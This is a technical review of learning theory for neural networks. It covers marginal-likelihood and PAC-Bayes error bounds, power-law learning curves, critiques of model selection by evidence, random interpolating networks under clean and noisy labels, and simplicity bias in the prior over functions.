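In the basic model of Haussler and colleagues, the target function is drawn at random from the prior. Suppose the posterior gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 on the next input. The true label is then 1 with probability 0.9, so a majority vote errs with probability 0.1 and the Gibbs classifier with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The expected information from the label is 0.33 nats (units of natural logarithm), about 1.8 times the Gibbs error. If the posterior probability is 0.99 instead, the information is about 2.8 times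 the Gibbs error. Haussler and colleagues prove that information gain gives an upper bound on the probability of a mistake and, through a version of Fano's inequality, a lower bound. The two bounds differ by at most a logarithmic factor.

They also show that if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the expected information per example never increases as examples accumulate. With a correct prior, the average of this quantity over all examples so far is at least as large as its latest value, so −ln P(S)/m tends to overestimate the current error.

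The labels of real photographs do not come from a random network, so the learner's prior may differ from the distribution Q that the target is drawn from. For this case, Haussler and colleagues bound the total number of mistakes by an entropy that depends only on Q, plus a penalty for the distance between Q and the prior. This limits the extra mistakes caused by a wrong prior if Q is known. For a real data set, where Q is unknown, the alternative is to assume something about the learning curve itself.

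### Power-law learning curves

Valle-Pérez and Louis assume that the error falls as a power of the number of examples, as many experiments with deep networks have found. Here ε(m) is the expected error of the Gibbs classifier after m examples, averaged over training sets. Their argument starts from the average increase in −ln P(S) with one more example.

If the posterior gives the wrong label a probability x on that example, the growth is −ln(1 − x), which is never less than x. Because −ln(1 − x) increases without limit as x approaches 1, they also assume that x never exceeds some fixed E below 1. The growth is then at most x multiplied by −ln(1 − E)/E, which is 4.65 when E = 0.99. Since the average of x is ε(m), the average growth lies between ε(m) and a fixed multiple of it.

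Their Lemma 6.3 states that the growth approaches Cε(m) for some constant C. Without a further condition, the proof shows only that the ratio of growth to error stays within a fixed range, not that it converges to a single value. The range is enough to determine the exponent of the bound.

Theorem 6.4 adds up the growth. If ε(m) approaches b·m^−α, with α between 0 and 1, the sum of the errors over the first m examples approaches b·m^(1−α)/(1 − α). Dividing by m gives the leading term of the bound,

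C × b·m^−α / (1 − α).

The bound falls with the same exponent as the error. Under the extra condition, C equals 1 and the bound is 1/(1 − α) times the error.

With b = 1, α = 0.3 and m = 10,000, the error is 10,000^−0.3, or about 0.063. Dividing by 0.7 gives a leading term of about 0.090. The leading term falls to 0.063 at about 33,000 examples, 3.3 times as many as the classifier needs to reach that error.

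The factor 1/(1 − α) is 1.1 for α = 0.1, 2 for α = 0.5 and 10 for α = 0.9, so the bound overstates the error more when learning is faster. At α = 1 the sum of the errors grows like ln m, and the ratio of the bound to the error grows without limit. Thresholds on a line are an example, since their error falls roughly as 1/m when the prior and the inputs are uniform. For α > 1 the sum converges, so the bound cannot fall faster than 1/m, however fast the error falls.

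Valle-Pérez and Louis describe the bound as asymptotically optimal up to a constant, because the average of a valid upper bound on the expected error cannot be smaller than the error. This result depends mainly on the power law, which the theorem assumes and does not derive from any property of networks, although Spigler, Geiger and Wyart proved a power law in 2019 for certain Gaussian processes with inputs on a lattice. The theorem also concerns the limit of large m and averages over training sets, so it doesn't guarantee a factor of 1.43 at 10,000 examples.

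The extra condition is that the variance of x, taken over training sets and new examples, becomes negligible compared with ε(m). This requires nearly all of the expected error to come from inputs on which the posterior is only slightly wrong. The variance is zero if x is the same for every input, and about as large as the error if the posterior is completely wrong about a few inputs and right about the rest. Valle-Pérez and Louis find it plausible that many real cases lie between these extremes.

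Suppose that the posterior is certain and correct except on a shrinking set of ambiguous inputs, where it gives each label a probability of one half. Each ambiguous example adds ln 2 = 0.69 to −ln P(S) but only 0.5 to the expected error, so C is 1.39, and for α = 0.3 the full factor is 1.98 instead of 1.43. Errors that cluster near a decision boundary behave roughly this way. The theorem's matching exponent is therefore more robust than its factor of 1/(1 − α).

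### When the evidence ranks models wrongly

A bound that is within a constant factor of the error can still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A has error 0.4·m^−0.2 and model B has error m^−0.3, with C = 1 for both. B has the lower error from about 9,500 examples onwards. But the leading term of B's bound still includes B's higher error at smaller sizes, so it falls below A's only at about 36,000 examples. Between those sizes, P(S) is higher for A even though B predicts better.

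Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) make a general version of this objection in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. The marginal likelihood evaluates the prior, but people choosing between trained models want to know how well the posterior will predict new data. When the chain rule splits the marginal likelihood into successive predictions, the first count as much as the last, although the first may have little to do with the error after training.

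Their simplest example is a Gaussian with a known variance of 1 and a Gaussian prior on its unknown mean. Once the variance of that prior exceeds about 10, widening it further leaves the predictions virtually unchanged, because the data determine the mean. The marginal likelihood, however, keeps falling about tenfold for every tenfold increase in the prior's standard deviation. A model with a narrow prior centred on the wrong value fits the data poorly but has a higher marginal likelihood than one with a very wide prior. In this comparison, the model with the wide prior also learns from fewer examples, which contradicts Lyle and colleagues' 2020 claim that models that train faster have higher marginal likelihoods.

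In the second example, Lotfi and colleagues fitted two models to 100 noisy points generated from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. One model had all nine frequencies and the other had only the lowest three. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the small model and 28.9 for the large one, although the large model fitted the true curve much better. The large model predicted new points better once it was trained on about 50 points, but its marginal likelihood was lower than the small model's until there were 297.

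The large model, with nine frequencies, had a lower marginal likelihood than the small one because its prior gave every frequency the same typical amplitude, while the true amplitudes fell as the inverse square of the frequency. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the large model the correct amplitudes, its predictions hardly changed, but its marginal likelihood rose to about that of the small model. So P(S) can be low because of a fault in the prior that the data soon correct.

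In both examples the model predicts a real number, and a single bad prediction can lower the log likelihood by any amount. In a classifier with two labels, an example adds only ln 2 to −ln P(S) if the prior gives each label probability 1/2. A hundred such examples add 69, which raises a bound on 10,000 examples by about 0.007. An example adds more than ln 2 only when the prior favours the wrong label. The first example also has no exact counterpart in a ReLU network without bias terms, because widening the prior on all the weights by the same factor only rescales the outputs. The labels do not change, and neither does P(S) under the 0-1 likelihood.

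The exponent also determines how much the early training examples contribute to −ln P(S). On a power-law learning curve, the first tenth of the examples contributes about 20% of the total when α = 0.3 and 79% when α = 0.9.

### Tests on neural networks

Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 convolutional and residual networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes. With a narrow prior on the weights (a precision, or inverse variance, of 100), networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. Widening the prior made this correlation negative but had little effect on accuracy. Tuning the prior's width separately for each layer made the correlation positive again. With one tuned prior width for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the purely convolutional networks.

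In a second comparison, they trained six architectures on training sets of 250 to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The marginal likelihood correlated positively with the quality of test predictions for small training sets and negatively for large ones. We would expect this if early predictions dominate the sum.

These experiments are weaker evidence against P(S) than the curve-fitting example, where the marginal likelihood is exact. For the networks, Lotfi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a single Gaussian around one trained parameter setting. They show its main defect with a model whose output is the sine of its one parameter. As a uniform prior on the parameter widens, the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant, because the sine repeats and the number of good settings grows with the range. The Laplace estimate includes only one of these settings,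 so it falls steadily. It also penalises a network for its number of parameters, even if they add nothing to the variety of functions. The negative correlations may therefore come partly from the approximation. Estimating P(S) directly in terms of functions would avoid both defects.

Lotfi and colleagues raise the separate objection that the marginal likelihood depends on the average performance of single networks, so it doesn't reflect how much better their combined predictions can be. This objection doesn't affect the use of P(S) to bound the error of the Gibbs classifier.

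### Dropping the first examples

The remedy that Lotfi and colleagues propose is the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first k terms of the chain rule. In the notation for classifiers its logarithm is

ln P(S) − ln P(S_k) = Σ ln p_i, summed over i from k + 1 to m.

Dropping the first k terms of log P(S) leaves the log probability that one function, drawn from the posterior after k examples, labels all the remaining examples correctly. Unlike P(S), this probability depends on which examples come first, so one averages its log over several random orders. On the power-law curve with α = 0.3 and 10,000 examples, the final error is 0.063. The average magnitude of the terms is 0.090 over all the examples and 0.069 without the first half.

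In the curve-fitting example, conditioning on most of the 100 points reversed the ranking and favoured the nine-frequency model, with a reported value of 28.9 against 11.45 for the small model. The 28.9 is probably a misprint, because it equals the nine-frequency model's full marginal likelihood, and even perfect knowledge of the curve would give an average of only about 14 on the remaining points. The learning curves still support the reversal, because the nine-frequency model predicts better after 50 points.

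Across the 25 image networks, the conditional version correlated positively with test accuracy for both narrow and wide priors. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions. They were accurate but overconfident in their wrong predictions, and correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

Lotfi and colleagues then used it to tune models that combine a neural network with a Gaussian process. When the models judged head poses from photographs of new people, the mean squared error fell from 0.12 to 0.066 for one type of model and from 0.10 to 0.076 for another, with large variation between runs. When they were trained on one set of handwritten characters and tested on another, accuracy improved for two of three model types, in one case from 73.1% to 75.3%, and fell slightly for the third, from 76.0% to 75.6%. In ordinary regression tasks, the advantage shrank as the training set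 grew.

The conditional marginal likelihood closely resembles testing on held-out data, which Lotfi and colleagues do not regard as a fault. The difference is that it scores the remaining examples jointly. If one parameter setting gives the correct labels of two examples the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and an equally likely setting gives them 0.9 and 0.1, scoring each example separately gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the joint probability is only 0.09. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a critical reply on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, concludes that the right criterion depends on the context and purpose of the task. That fits the chain rule, since the full sum measures how well the prior predicts all the labels, and the later terms measure how well the model predicts after conditioning on the earlier examples.

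### Priors built from part of the data

The same step is available in PAC-Bayes theory. One can take the posterior after the first k examples as a new prior and apply the theorem to the other m − k, which played no part in choosing it. Conditioning this new prior on the remaining examples gives the same final posterior as before, but the bound becomes

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln P(S_k)/P(S) + ln(2(m − k)/δ)) / (m − k − 1).

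The numerator no longer includes the loss from the first k predictions, but the denominator is also smaller because those k examples no longer count as evidence. The table shows this trade-off for the power-law curve with b = 1, α = 0.3, 10,000 examples in total and δ = 0.05. It approximates the logarithms of the prior masses by their leading terms, with C = 1.

| Examples used to build the prior | Examples left for the bound | Right side of the bound |
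|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.091 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.072 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.075 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 0.148 |

Using half the data for the prior removes most of the gap between the bound and the true error of 0.063. With only 100 examples left, the confidence term ln(2(m − k)/δ) is larger than the term for the remaining predictions, and the bound is worse than with a prior that uses no data. Lotfi and colleagues note that bounds with data-dependent priors are often tighter than the best possible bound with a prior fixed in advance.

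A bound of this kind is open to Picard-Weibel and colleagues' objection to priors trained on part of the data. Only the full P(S), including the high-loss first predictions, measures how well the random network's own prior suited the labels.

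## Proofs about randomly chosen networks that fit the data

P(S) usually has to be estimated, but it has a simple lower bound. If the labels come from a target function that the network can compute, the target always fits the training set S, so P(S) is at least the target's prior probability, p. A proof that p is not too small therefore bounds the error for training sets of every size, without any estimate of P(S).

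### Learning from about 1/p guesses

We can write down the list of guess-and-check draws before seeing the training data. Each entry is the target with probability p, so the first τ entries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^τ, which is at most e^(−pτ). For τ = ln(1/δ)/p, this is at most δ. The search stops at the target if it has not stopped earlier, so with probability at least 1 − δ it returns one of τ functions that were chosen without seeing the data. Learning from a fixed class of τ functions takes about ln τ / ε examples to reach an error of ε, and ln τ is close to ln 1/p. Ten times as many guesses would add only 2.3 to ln τ, so the exact number hardly matters.

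Pakman and colleagues trace this argument to two papers from 2024. One is Yakir Berchenko's *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning*, which analyses a "naive algorithm" equivalent to guess and check and proves results for random trees that learn Boolean functions. The other is the paper by Buzaglo and colleagues, who apply the argument to neural networks. They prove that if p < 1/2 and δ < 1/5, a single network drawn from the posterior has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the number of examples exceeds

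(ln 1/p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

If p is 10^−619, the prior mass in the earlier example, then 10,000 examples guarantee an error of at most about 0.144 at δ = 0.05. The marginal-likelihood bound gave 0.134 for the average error. A corollary shows that with 20,000 examples and the same p, networks with an error of 10% or more almost certainly fill less than 10^−41 of the volume that fits the data.

A fixed p also limits the learning curve. By the chain rule, the expected errors of the Gibbs classifier over a growing training set add up to at most ln 1/p, however many examples are added. The earlier power-law curve, with b = 1 and α = 0.3, accumulates about 901 expected errors over 10,000 examples, so it is possible only if p is below about 10^−391. It can't continue indefinitely for any target with positive prior probability.

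### Why a wide network favours a narrow teacher

It remains to show that p is large for some interesting targets. Buzaglo and colleagues first illustrate this with functions described by strings of bits. Suppose that a string of 1,000 random bits describes a function, and that everything after the first end marker has no effect. A function whose description takes 20 bits, including the marker, then has a prior probability of at least 2^−20, because the other 980 bits can take any value. These unused bits create the preference for short descriptions, which would have no advantage if every valid description were equally likely.

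Unused weights have the same effect in a neural network. The teacher is the network that produces the labels, and the student is a larger network that learns from them. For example, the teacher might have 20 inputs and 3 hidden units, and the student 1,000 hidden units, both without bias terms. The student computes the teacher's function if three of its units copy the teacher's and the other 997 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 60 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, and the remaining 19,940 weights can take any value.

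If each weight takes one of four values with equal probability, p is at least 4^−1060, so ln 1/p is at most about 1,469. Counting all the ways to place the three units among the thousand lowers this upper bound by only about 21.

The theorem for deeper networks has four conditions:

- The teacher and the student are fully connected networks of the same depth, and the student is wider.
- Every parameter takes one of Q values, including zero. Such parameters are called quantised.
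- The prior draws each parameter independently and uniformly from these values.
- The activation function maps zero to zero, as the ReLU does, so that a unit with no input has no effect.

Let d_l be the student's width in layer l and d*_l the teacher's, with layer 0 as the input. For a plain network,

ln 1/p ≤ ln Q × Σ (d*_l d_(l−1) + d*_l), summed over the layers.

The student's width d_(l−1) appears because each unit that copies the teacher must have zero weights from all the redundant units in the layer below. A network whose units each have an adjustable scale factor can avoid most of these constraints. Setting a redundant unit's scale and bias to zero switches it off, whatever its incoming weights, and the sum becomes Σ (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l).

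The table applies these formulas to networks with 100 inputs, two hidden layers and one output, where each parameter can take four values. Each hidden layer has 10 units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. The first and last rows use the classical bound for a finite class.

| What the bound counts | Parameters | Examples for 10% error, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters of the teacher | 1,131 | 16,000 |
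| Fixed parameters, student with scale factors | 5,112 | 71,000 |
| Fixed parameters, plain student | 12,021 | 167,000 |
| All parameters of the plain student | 1,103,001 | 15.3 million |

Even without an explicit preference for small networks, random sampling needs about 90 times fewer examples than the plain student's parameter count would suggest. The number of examples needed still grows with the student's width, but with scale factors it grows only in proportion to the number of units. Similar formulas hold for convolutional networks, with the number of channels in place of the width.

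The theorem replaces an assumption about P(S) with one about the target, which nobody has verified for real data either. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the results of image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For ResNet18, a standard network with a test error of about 30%, the teacher could have an eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. For the larger ResNet50, with an error of 25%, it could have a twentieth as many, or about 159,000 parameters. Both figures assume two-bit weights.

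A network of that size can compute complicated functions, but to serve as the teacher it would have to label every image correctly. No known network does this even for handwritten digits, and ordinary training might not find such a teacher if it existed. The calculation is also rough because the theorem covers two classes and ImageNet has a thousand. Buzaglo and colleagues have a version of the theorem for teachers that make some errors, but the number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

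Quantisation is a milder restriction, since computers store every weight with finitely many bits. But ln Q is 16 times as large at 32 bits per weight as at two bits. For continuous weights, the probability of copying the teacher exactly is zero, so the proof must count approximate copies that give the same training labels. Buzaglo and colleagues do this for networks with one hidden layer, if the training inputs are at least some minimum angle from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch. For Gaussian inputs, they found that this angle is close to the limit of numerical precision, which makes the bound no better than the quantised one.

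### The cost of fitting wrong labels

These results assume that every label agrees with the teacher. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) allows some labels to be wrong. Each training and test label is flipped with probability ε*, so even the teacher has an error of ε*. A network that fits the training set exactly must also reproduce the training flips, which carry no information about new examples.

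The cost of reproducing them follows from counting. For N examples, the number of ways to choose which labels are wrong is about 2^(N·H(ε*)), where

H(q) = −q log2 q − (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

is the binary entropy. With 10% of labels flipped, H is 0.47, so the flips in 10,000 labels amount to about 4,690 bits. With clean labels, ln 1/P(S) never exceeds ln 1/p. With noisy labels it keeps growing in proportion to N, and the bound on the error no longer falls to zero.

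Harel and colleagues prove that a network can fit the data while staying close to this minimum. The weights and unit outputs in their networks are all 0 or 1. One part of the network copies the teacher, a second part outputs 1 on exactly the training examples with wrong labels, and the last layers reverse the teacher's answer wherever the second part outputs 1. The hard step in the proof is building the second part with only about N·H(ε*) weights. As before, scale factors of zero can switch off the student's other units.

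P(S) is then at least 2^(−N·H(ε*)), up to smaller terms. Since the guaranteed accuracy is roughly the N-th root of P(S), the error is at most about 1 − 2^(−H(ε*)). This holds even if the flips depend on the input, for instance if ambiguous images are more likely to have wrong labels.

If the flips are independent of the input, the error has a definite limit. Let r be the proportion of new inputs on which a random interpolating network disagrees with the teacher. The network must disagree on the flipped training examples and agree on the others. An information argument shows that this costs at least

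N × (ε* log2(1/r) + (1 − ε*) log2(1/(1 − r)))

bits. This expression has its minimum at r = ε*, where it equals N·H(ε*). Because the construction shows that the cost is no more than about N·H(ε*), r must be close to ε*. A network that fits 10% wrong labels therefore disagrees with the teacher on about 10% of new inputs. Measured against noisy test labels, its error is 2ε*(1 − ε*), the probability that exactly one of two independent flips occurs.

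| Labels flipped | Error of the teacher | Error of a random interpolator, independent flips | Upper bound, any flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 42.0% | 45.7% |

Researchers call overfitting benign if the error still approaches the best possible value, catastrophic if it is no better than a trivial guess, and tempered if it lies in between. Random interpolators are tempered. When few labels are flipped, fitting the data exactly roughly doubles the error. The same limits hold for the interpolating network with the fewest weights, so choosing the smallest network gives no lower error than a random draw. A majority vote might do better if different networks disagree with the teacher on different inputs, but the theorem covers only single networks.

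The conditions are much further from practice than those for clean labels. The network needs at least 16 layers, and its width must exceed the teacher's by more than N^(3/4). The theorem is informative only if the total number of units is small compared with N. With N = 10,000 examples, N^(3/4) is 1,000, so 15 hidden layers of that width contain 15,000 units. Even without the logarithmic factors, N must reach about half a billion before the number of units falls to a tenth of N. The number of examples must also be large compared with the square of the number of inputs. For images of 784 black or white pixels, that square is about 615,000, ten times the size of the MNIST training set. The theorem shows how much error exact fitting adds in a suitable limit, and its percentages are not predictions for any current network.

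### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Both families of bounds weaken if the network gets wider and the number of examples stays the same. Since they are upper bounds, this does not prove that the error itself rises. Alexander and colleagues prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the error can rise in a problem simpler than image classification.

These proofs simplify the network by removing its activation functions, which leaves a deep linear network, or by restricting them. The layers of a deep linear network multiply together into a single matrix. If the layers are wide enough, adding more changes the probability of each function under random weights but not the set of possible functions. Hanin and Zlokapa study Bayesian inference in such networks in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022). Pakman and colleagues connect this and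 other theoretical papers with the volume hypothesis.

Alexander and colleagues consider reconstructing a matrix from weighted sums of its entries, when there are too few of these measurements to determine an arbitrary matrix. The task is solvable if the matrix has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few patterns. For example, the two rows of a two-by-two matrix of rank one are proportional, so three nonzero entries determine the fourth. The learner represents the unknown matrix as a product of weight matrices, one per layer. Guess and check draws these weight matrices at random until the squared error on the measurements falls below a fixed threshold.

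The first theorem covers activation functions with σ(−a) = −σ(a), including the linear one. As the width grows, the probability that guess and check finds a matrix with low error on the missing information approaches the probability for a random draw that ignores the measurements. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

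This happens because the entries of a very wide random product become independent Gaussian numbers, so in the two-by-two example, knowing three of them does not help predict the fourth. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved, however, that for two linear layers and suitable measurements, gradient descent from a small random start recovers the matrix with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. According to Alexander and colleagues, the two results together are the first proof that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent.

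The second theorem shows that the probability that guess and check fails to generalise is at most a constant divided by the network's depth. In a product of many random Gaussian matrices, one direction comes to dominate, so the product is close to rank one. The theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank one, so almost every draw that fits the measurements is close to it. It also assumes linear layers, measurements that approximately preserve the size of low-rank matrices, and a prior that rescales the product to a fixed size.

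Alexander and colleagues also ran experiments with five-by-five matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. With two layers, guess and check got worse as the width increased, until it did no better than a random draw. With a width of five, it improved as they added layers, up to ten. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations, and somewhat less well with a leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover. They could not run the comparison with ordinary ReLUs because guess and check took too many draws.

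The result for width shows that the volume hypothesis does not hold for all architectures, but the result does not transfer directly to image classifiers. The proof treats each column of the matrix as the output of a network whose input has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs are perpendicular to one another, and the symmetric activation keeps their outputs uncorrelated. Two different images are usually not perpendicular, so a wide random network's outputs on them remain correlated, and the label of one image can carry information about the label of the other.

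The theorem also holds the training threshold fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't establish whether a strict enough threshold at each width would restore good generalisation. The result for depth, like the one for the two-input perceptron, depends on the prior matching the target, because a deep linear prior favours rank one and the true matrix has rank one. The theorem doesn't cover targets of higher rank.

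### When the error is exactly zero

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves a stronger kind of result for networks that predict real numbers. Above a certain number of training examples, a random network that fits them exactly has zero generalisation error.

The argument is based on counting dimensions. Let D be the number of parameters in the student, and D* the dimension of the set of parameter settings that compute the teacher's function. Each training example is an equation that the parameters must satisfy. A new example typically lowers the dimension of the set of wrong solutions by at least one but leaves the correct solutions untouched. After D − D* + 1 examples, the wrong solutions have a lower dimension than the correct ones. They then have zero volume within the set of all solutions, just as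 a line has zero area within a plane, so a random draw from the solutions almost surely avoids them.

For a fully connected student of the same depth as the teacher, Yoshida and colleagues show that the required number is at most

Σ (d*_l d_(l−1) + d*_l) + 1.

This is one more than the number of fixed parameters in the theorem for plain quantised networks. For the networks in the table above, it means 12,022 examples for zero error, compared with 167,000 for an error of 10%. The numbers differ because a real-valued output can contain unlimited information, while a binary class label contains at most one bit. A label only restricts the parameters to one side of a boundary, which usually leaves the dimension unchanged, so the theorem doesn't apply to the 0-1 likelihood.

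It also requires noiseless data, inputs from a continuous distribution, a teacher that the student can reproduce exactly, and smooth (analytic) activation functions such as tanh, which excludes ReLUs. Guess and check can't sample the exact solutions, because they have zero prior probability. Yoshida and colleagues therefore also prove that, with high probability, parameters within a small distance of an exact solution have a squared error at most proportional to the square of that distance.

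For deep linear networks, the stated bound is the number of parameters in the teacher plus one, regardless of the student's size. The published proof of this case seems to contain a mistake, because it uses a fixed bias term to cancel a quantity that varies with the input. The bound is still correct, because three points in general position determine the three coefficients of a linear function of two inputs plus a constant. Every linear network that exactly fits those points therefore computes the teacher's function, however it was chosen.

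In the main experiment, Yoshida and colleagues used guess and check to draw 1,000 student networks for each training-set size. Each network had two inputs and two, four or six linear layers, and was accepted if its training loss was below 0.01. The test loss was low by the predicted 22 examples, as the theorem requires, but three exact examples would have been enough, which weakens the experiment.

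A second experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Guess and check was too slow, so Yoshida and colleagues trained 2,000 networks per training-set size with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. They also removed about 9% of the test images as ambiguous. To estimate D*, they trained another 30,000 networks on the full training set and measured the dimension of the region that their parameters occupied. A sample of 30,000 points can't reveal more than 29,999 dimensions, so this method may underestimate D*. An underestimate would make the predicted number of examples too large, and the prediction easier to satisfy. The low test losses beyond that number agree with the theorem, but they are weak evidence that it explains how LeNet generalises.

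## Small networks whose prior can be counted

The proofs about random interpolating networks apply only if the target has a large enough prior probability, which nobody can compute for a real data set. If a network has very few possible inputs, however, one can estimate the prior by drawing parameters at random and counting how often each function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for a network with seven binary inputs.

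### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one output. It had about 2,000 parameters. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so each function is a string of 128 binary labels, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) functions. The network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew its parameters from Gaussian and uniform distributions with several variances, making 10^10 draws for one distribution and 10^7 for each of the others.

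When they ranked the functions by frequency, the result closely followed Zipf's law, best known from the frequencies of words, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128).

This formula has no adjustable parameters. The constant ln 2^128, about 88.7, makes the probabilities of all 2^128 functions add up to roughly 1. Changing the parameter distribution had very little effect on the curve.

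| Rank of the function | Probability under Zipf's law | Expected appearances in 10^10 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 113 million |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^−5 | 113,000 |
| 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^−10 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^−22 | 10^−12 |
| 2^128 (last) | 3.3 × 10^−41 | 3 × 10^−31 |

The counts can test Zipf's law only down to a rank of about 10^8, a range of about eight orders of magnitude in probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, but this figure assumes that the law holds for all 2^128 functions. The ratio of the largest probability to the smallest would then equal the number of functions, about 10^38.5.

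If the law holds throughout, the hundred million most probable functions together account for only about a fifth of the prior. The other four fifths belong to functions that 10^10 draws would typically produce once or not at all. Counting also overestimates the probability of the rare functions that do appear. A function seen once in N draws gets an estimate of 1/N, even if its true probability is far lower, so Valle Pérez and colleagues usually remove such points from their plots.

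### Which functions are common

To compare probability with simplicity, they measured the complexity of each function's string of labels, with the inputs in numerical order. They used the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which reads through a string and builds a dictionary of new patterns, called words. A regular string produces few words. For a string of 128 labels, the complexity K is 7 times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. The two constant strings have K = 7 by definition. The alternating string 0101… produces three words, so its complexity is 21, while random strings have complexities of up to about 179.

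In a sample of 10^8 draws, every function with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The highest probability found at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased. Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar patterns with other measures, including the length of the shortest Boolean expression they could find for each function and the fraction of inputs whose label changes when one digit changes.

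Lempel-Ziv complexity is only a rough guide to the length of the shortest description. Its top value of 179 is too high, since writing out all 128 binary labels takes only 128 bits. It also depends on the order of the inputs, and a complicated order could make a simple function look complex. Several measures agree, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of Lempel-Ziv complexity, but this agreement does not show which kind of simplicity the network is biased towards.

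A bias towards functions with very unequal numbers of zeros and ones cannot fully explain why generalisation error varies between targets. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a smaller network on targets with exactly 64 of each, and the error still varied considerably and tended to rise with the target's complexity.

### The coding argument

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this pattern because of a result in algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object x by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length is called the Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), and no algorithm can compute it in general. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that a universal computer running a random program outputs a string x with probability 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor. Short programs have an advantage for the same reason that short descriptions did in the earlier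 example of random bits.

A neural network isn't a universal computer, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a weaker result in 2018 for a wide class of maps from inputs to outputs. Applied to the parameter-function map, it is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is a computable estimate of complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv measure. The constants a and b depend on the map and the estimate but not on f.

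The bound comes from a coding argument. Anyone who knows the architecture and the parameter distribution can in principle calculate P(f) for every function. A standard result in coding theory then assigns each function its own code word of about log2 1/P(f) bits. The code word and a description of the network together determine f, so the Kolmogorov complexity of f is at most

log2 1/P(f) + the length of the network's description + a constant.

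Rearranging this gives an upper bound on P(f) that falls as 2^−K(f). The constants a and b account for using an estimate in place of the true Kolmogorov complexity.

The argument is informative only if the network's description is short compared with that of a typical function. Valle Pérez and colleagues list four further conditions: many parameter settings must give the same function, there must be many possible functions, the map from parameters to functions must be nonlinear, and its outputs must not be mainly pseudorandom. A pseudorandom string, such as the digits of π, has a short description that practical complexity measures can't detect.

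They argue that a network meets the condition on length because its description grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs n, while a typical function needs 2^n bits. This is convincing for large n, but with seven inputs a function needs at most 128 bits, and a program that builds and evaluates a network could easily be longer. For this system, the counts support the exponential fall better than the theorem does.

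Even for large networks, the theorem implies only that a very probable function must have a short description. A function with a short description can still be very improbable, so the theorem does not prove that the prior favours simple functions. A uniform prior, which gives every function a probability of 2^−128, satisfies the bound with a = 1 and b close to zero. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that if a map is biased, the bias will follow the bound.

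### An exact result for the perceptron

A perceptron's prior is provably biased. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2019 that the number of inputs a random perceptron without a constant term labels 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. This explains the fractions in the two-input example.

This can be proved by reversing the signs of some of the weights. For any weights w and any set A of positions, let a be the input with ones exactly at the positions in A. After the signs of the weights in A are reversed, the weighted sum of an input x equals the old sum of x with its digits in A flipped, minus the old sum of a. The number of inputs now labelled 1 is therefore the number of inputs whose old sum was larger than that of a. Each of the 2^n possible sets A corresponds to a different input a, and the old sums of these inputs are almost surely all different, so each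 set gives a different number between 0 and 2^n − 1. Because the weight distribution is symmetric, all 2^n choices of signs are equally likely, so each number has the same probability.

With seven inputs, the constant function 0 has a probability of 1/128, the same as all the functions with exactly 64 ones combined. If all strings of 128 labels were equally likely, the constant function would have a probability of 2^−128.

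The theorem concerns the proportion of ones, which is a crude measure of complexity. The string 0101… contains as many ones as zeros, yet the function it represents just copies the last input. According to *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the 2019 paper found that, among functions with the same proportion of ones, those with low Lempel-Ziv complexity tend to be more probable. For example, 0101… is much more common than the average function with equal numbers of each label. The 2019 paper also found that, for infinitely wide ReLU networks, the preference for unequal proportions becomes stronger with every added layer.

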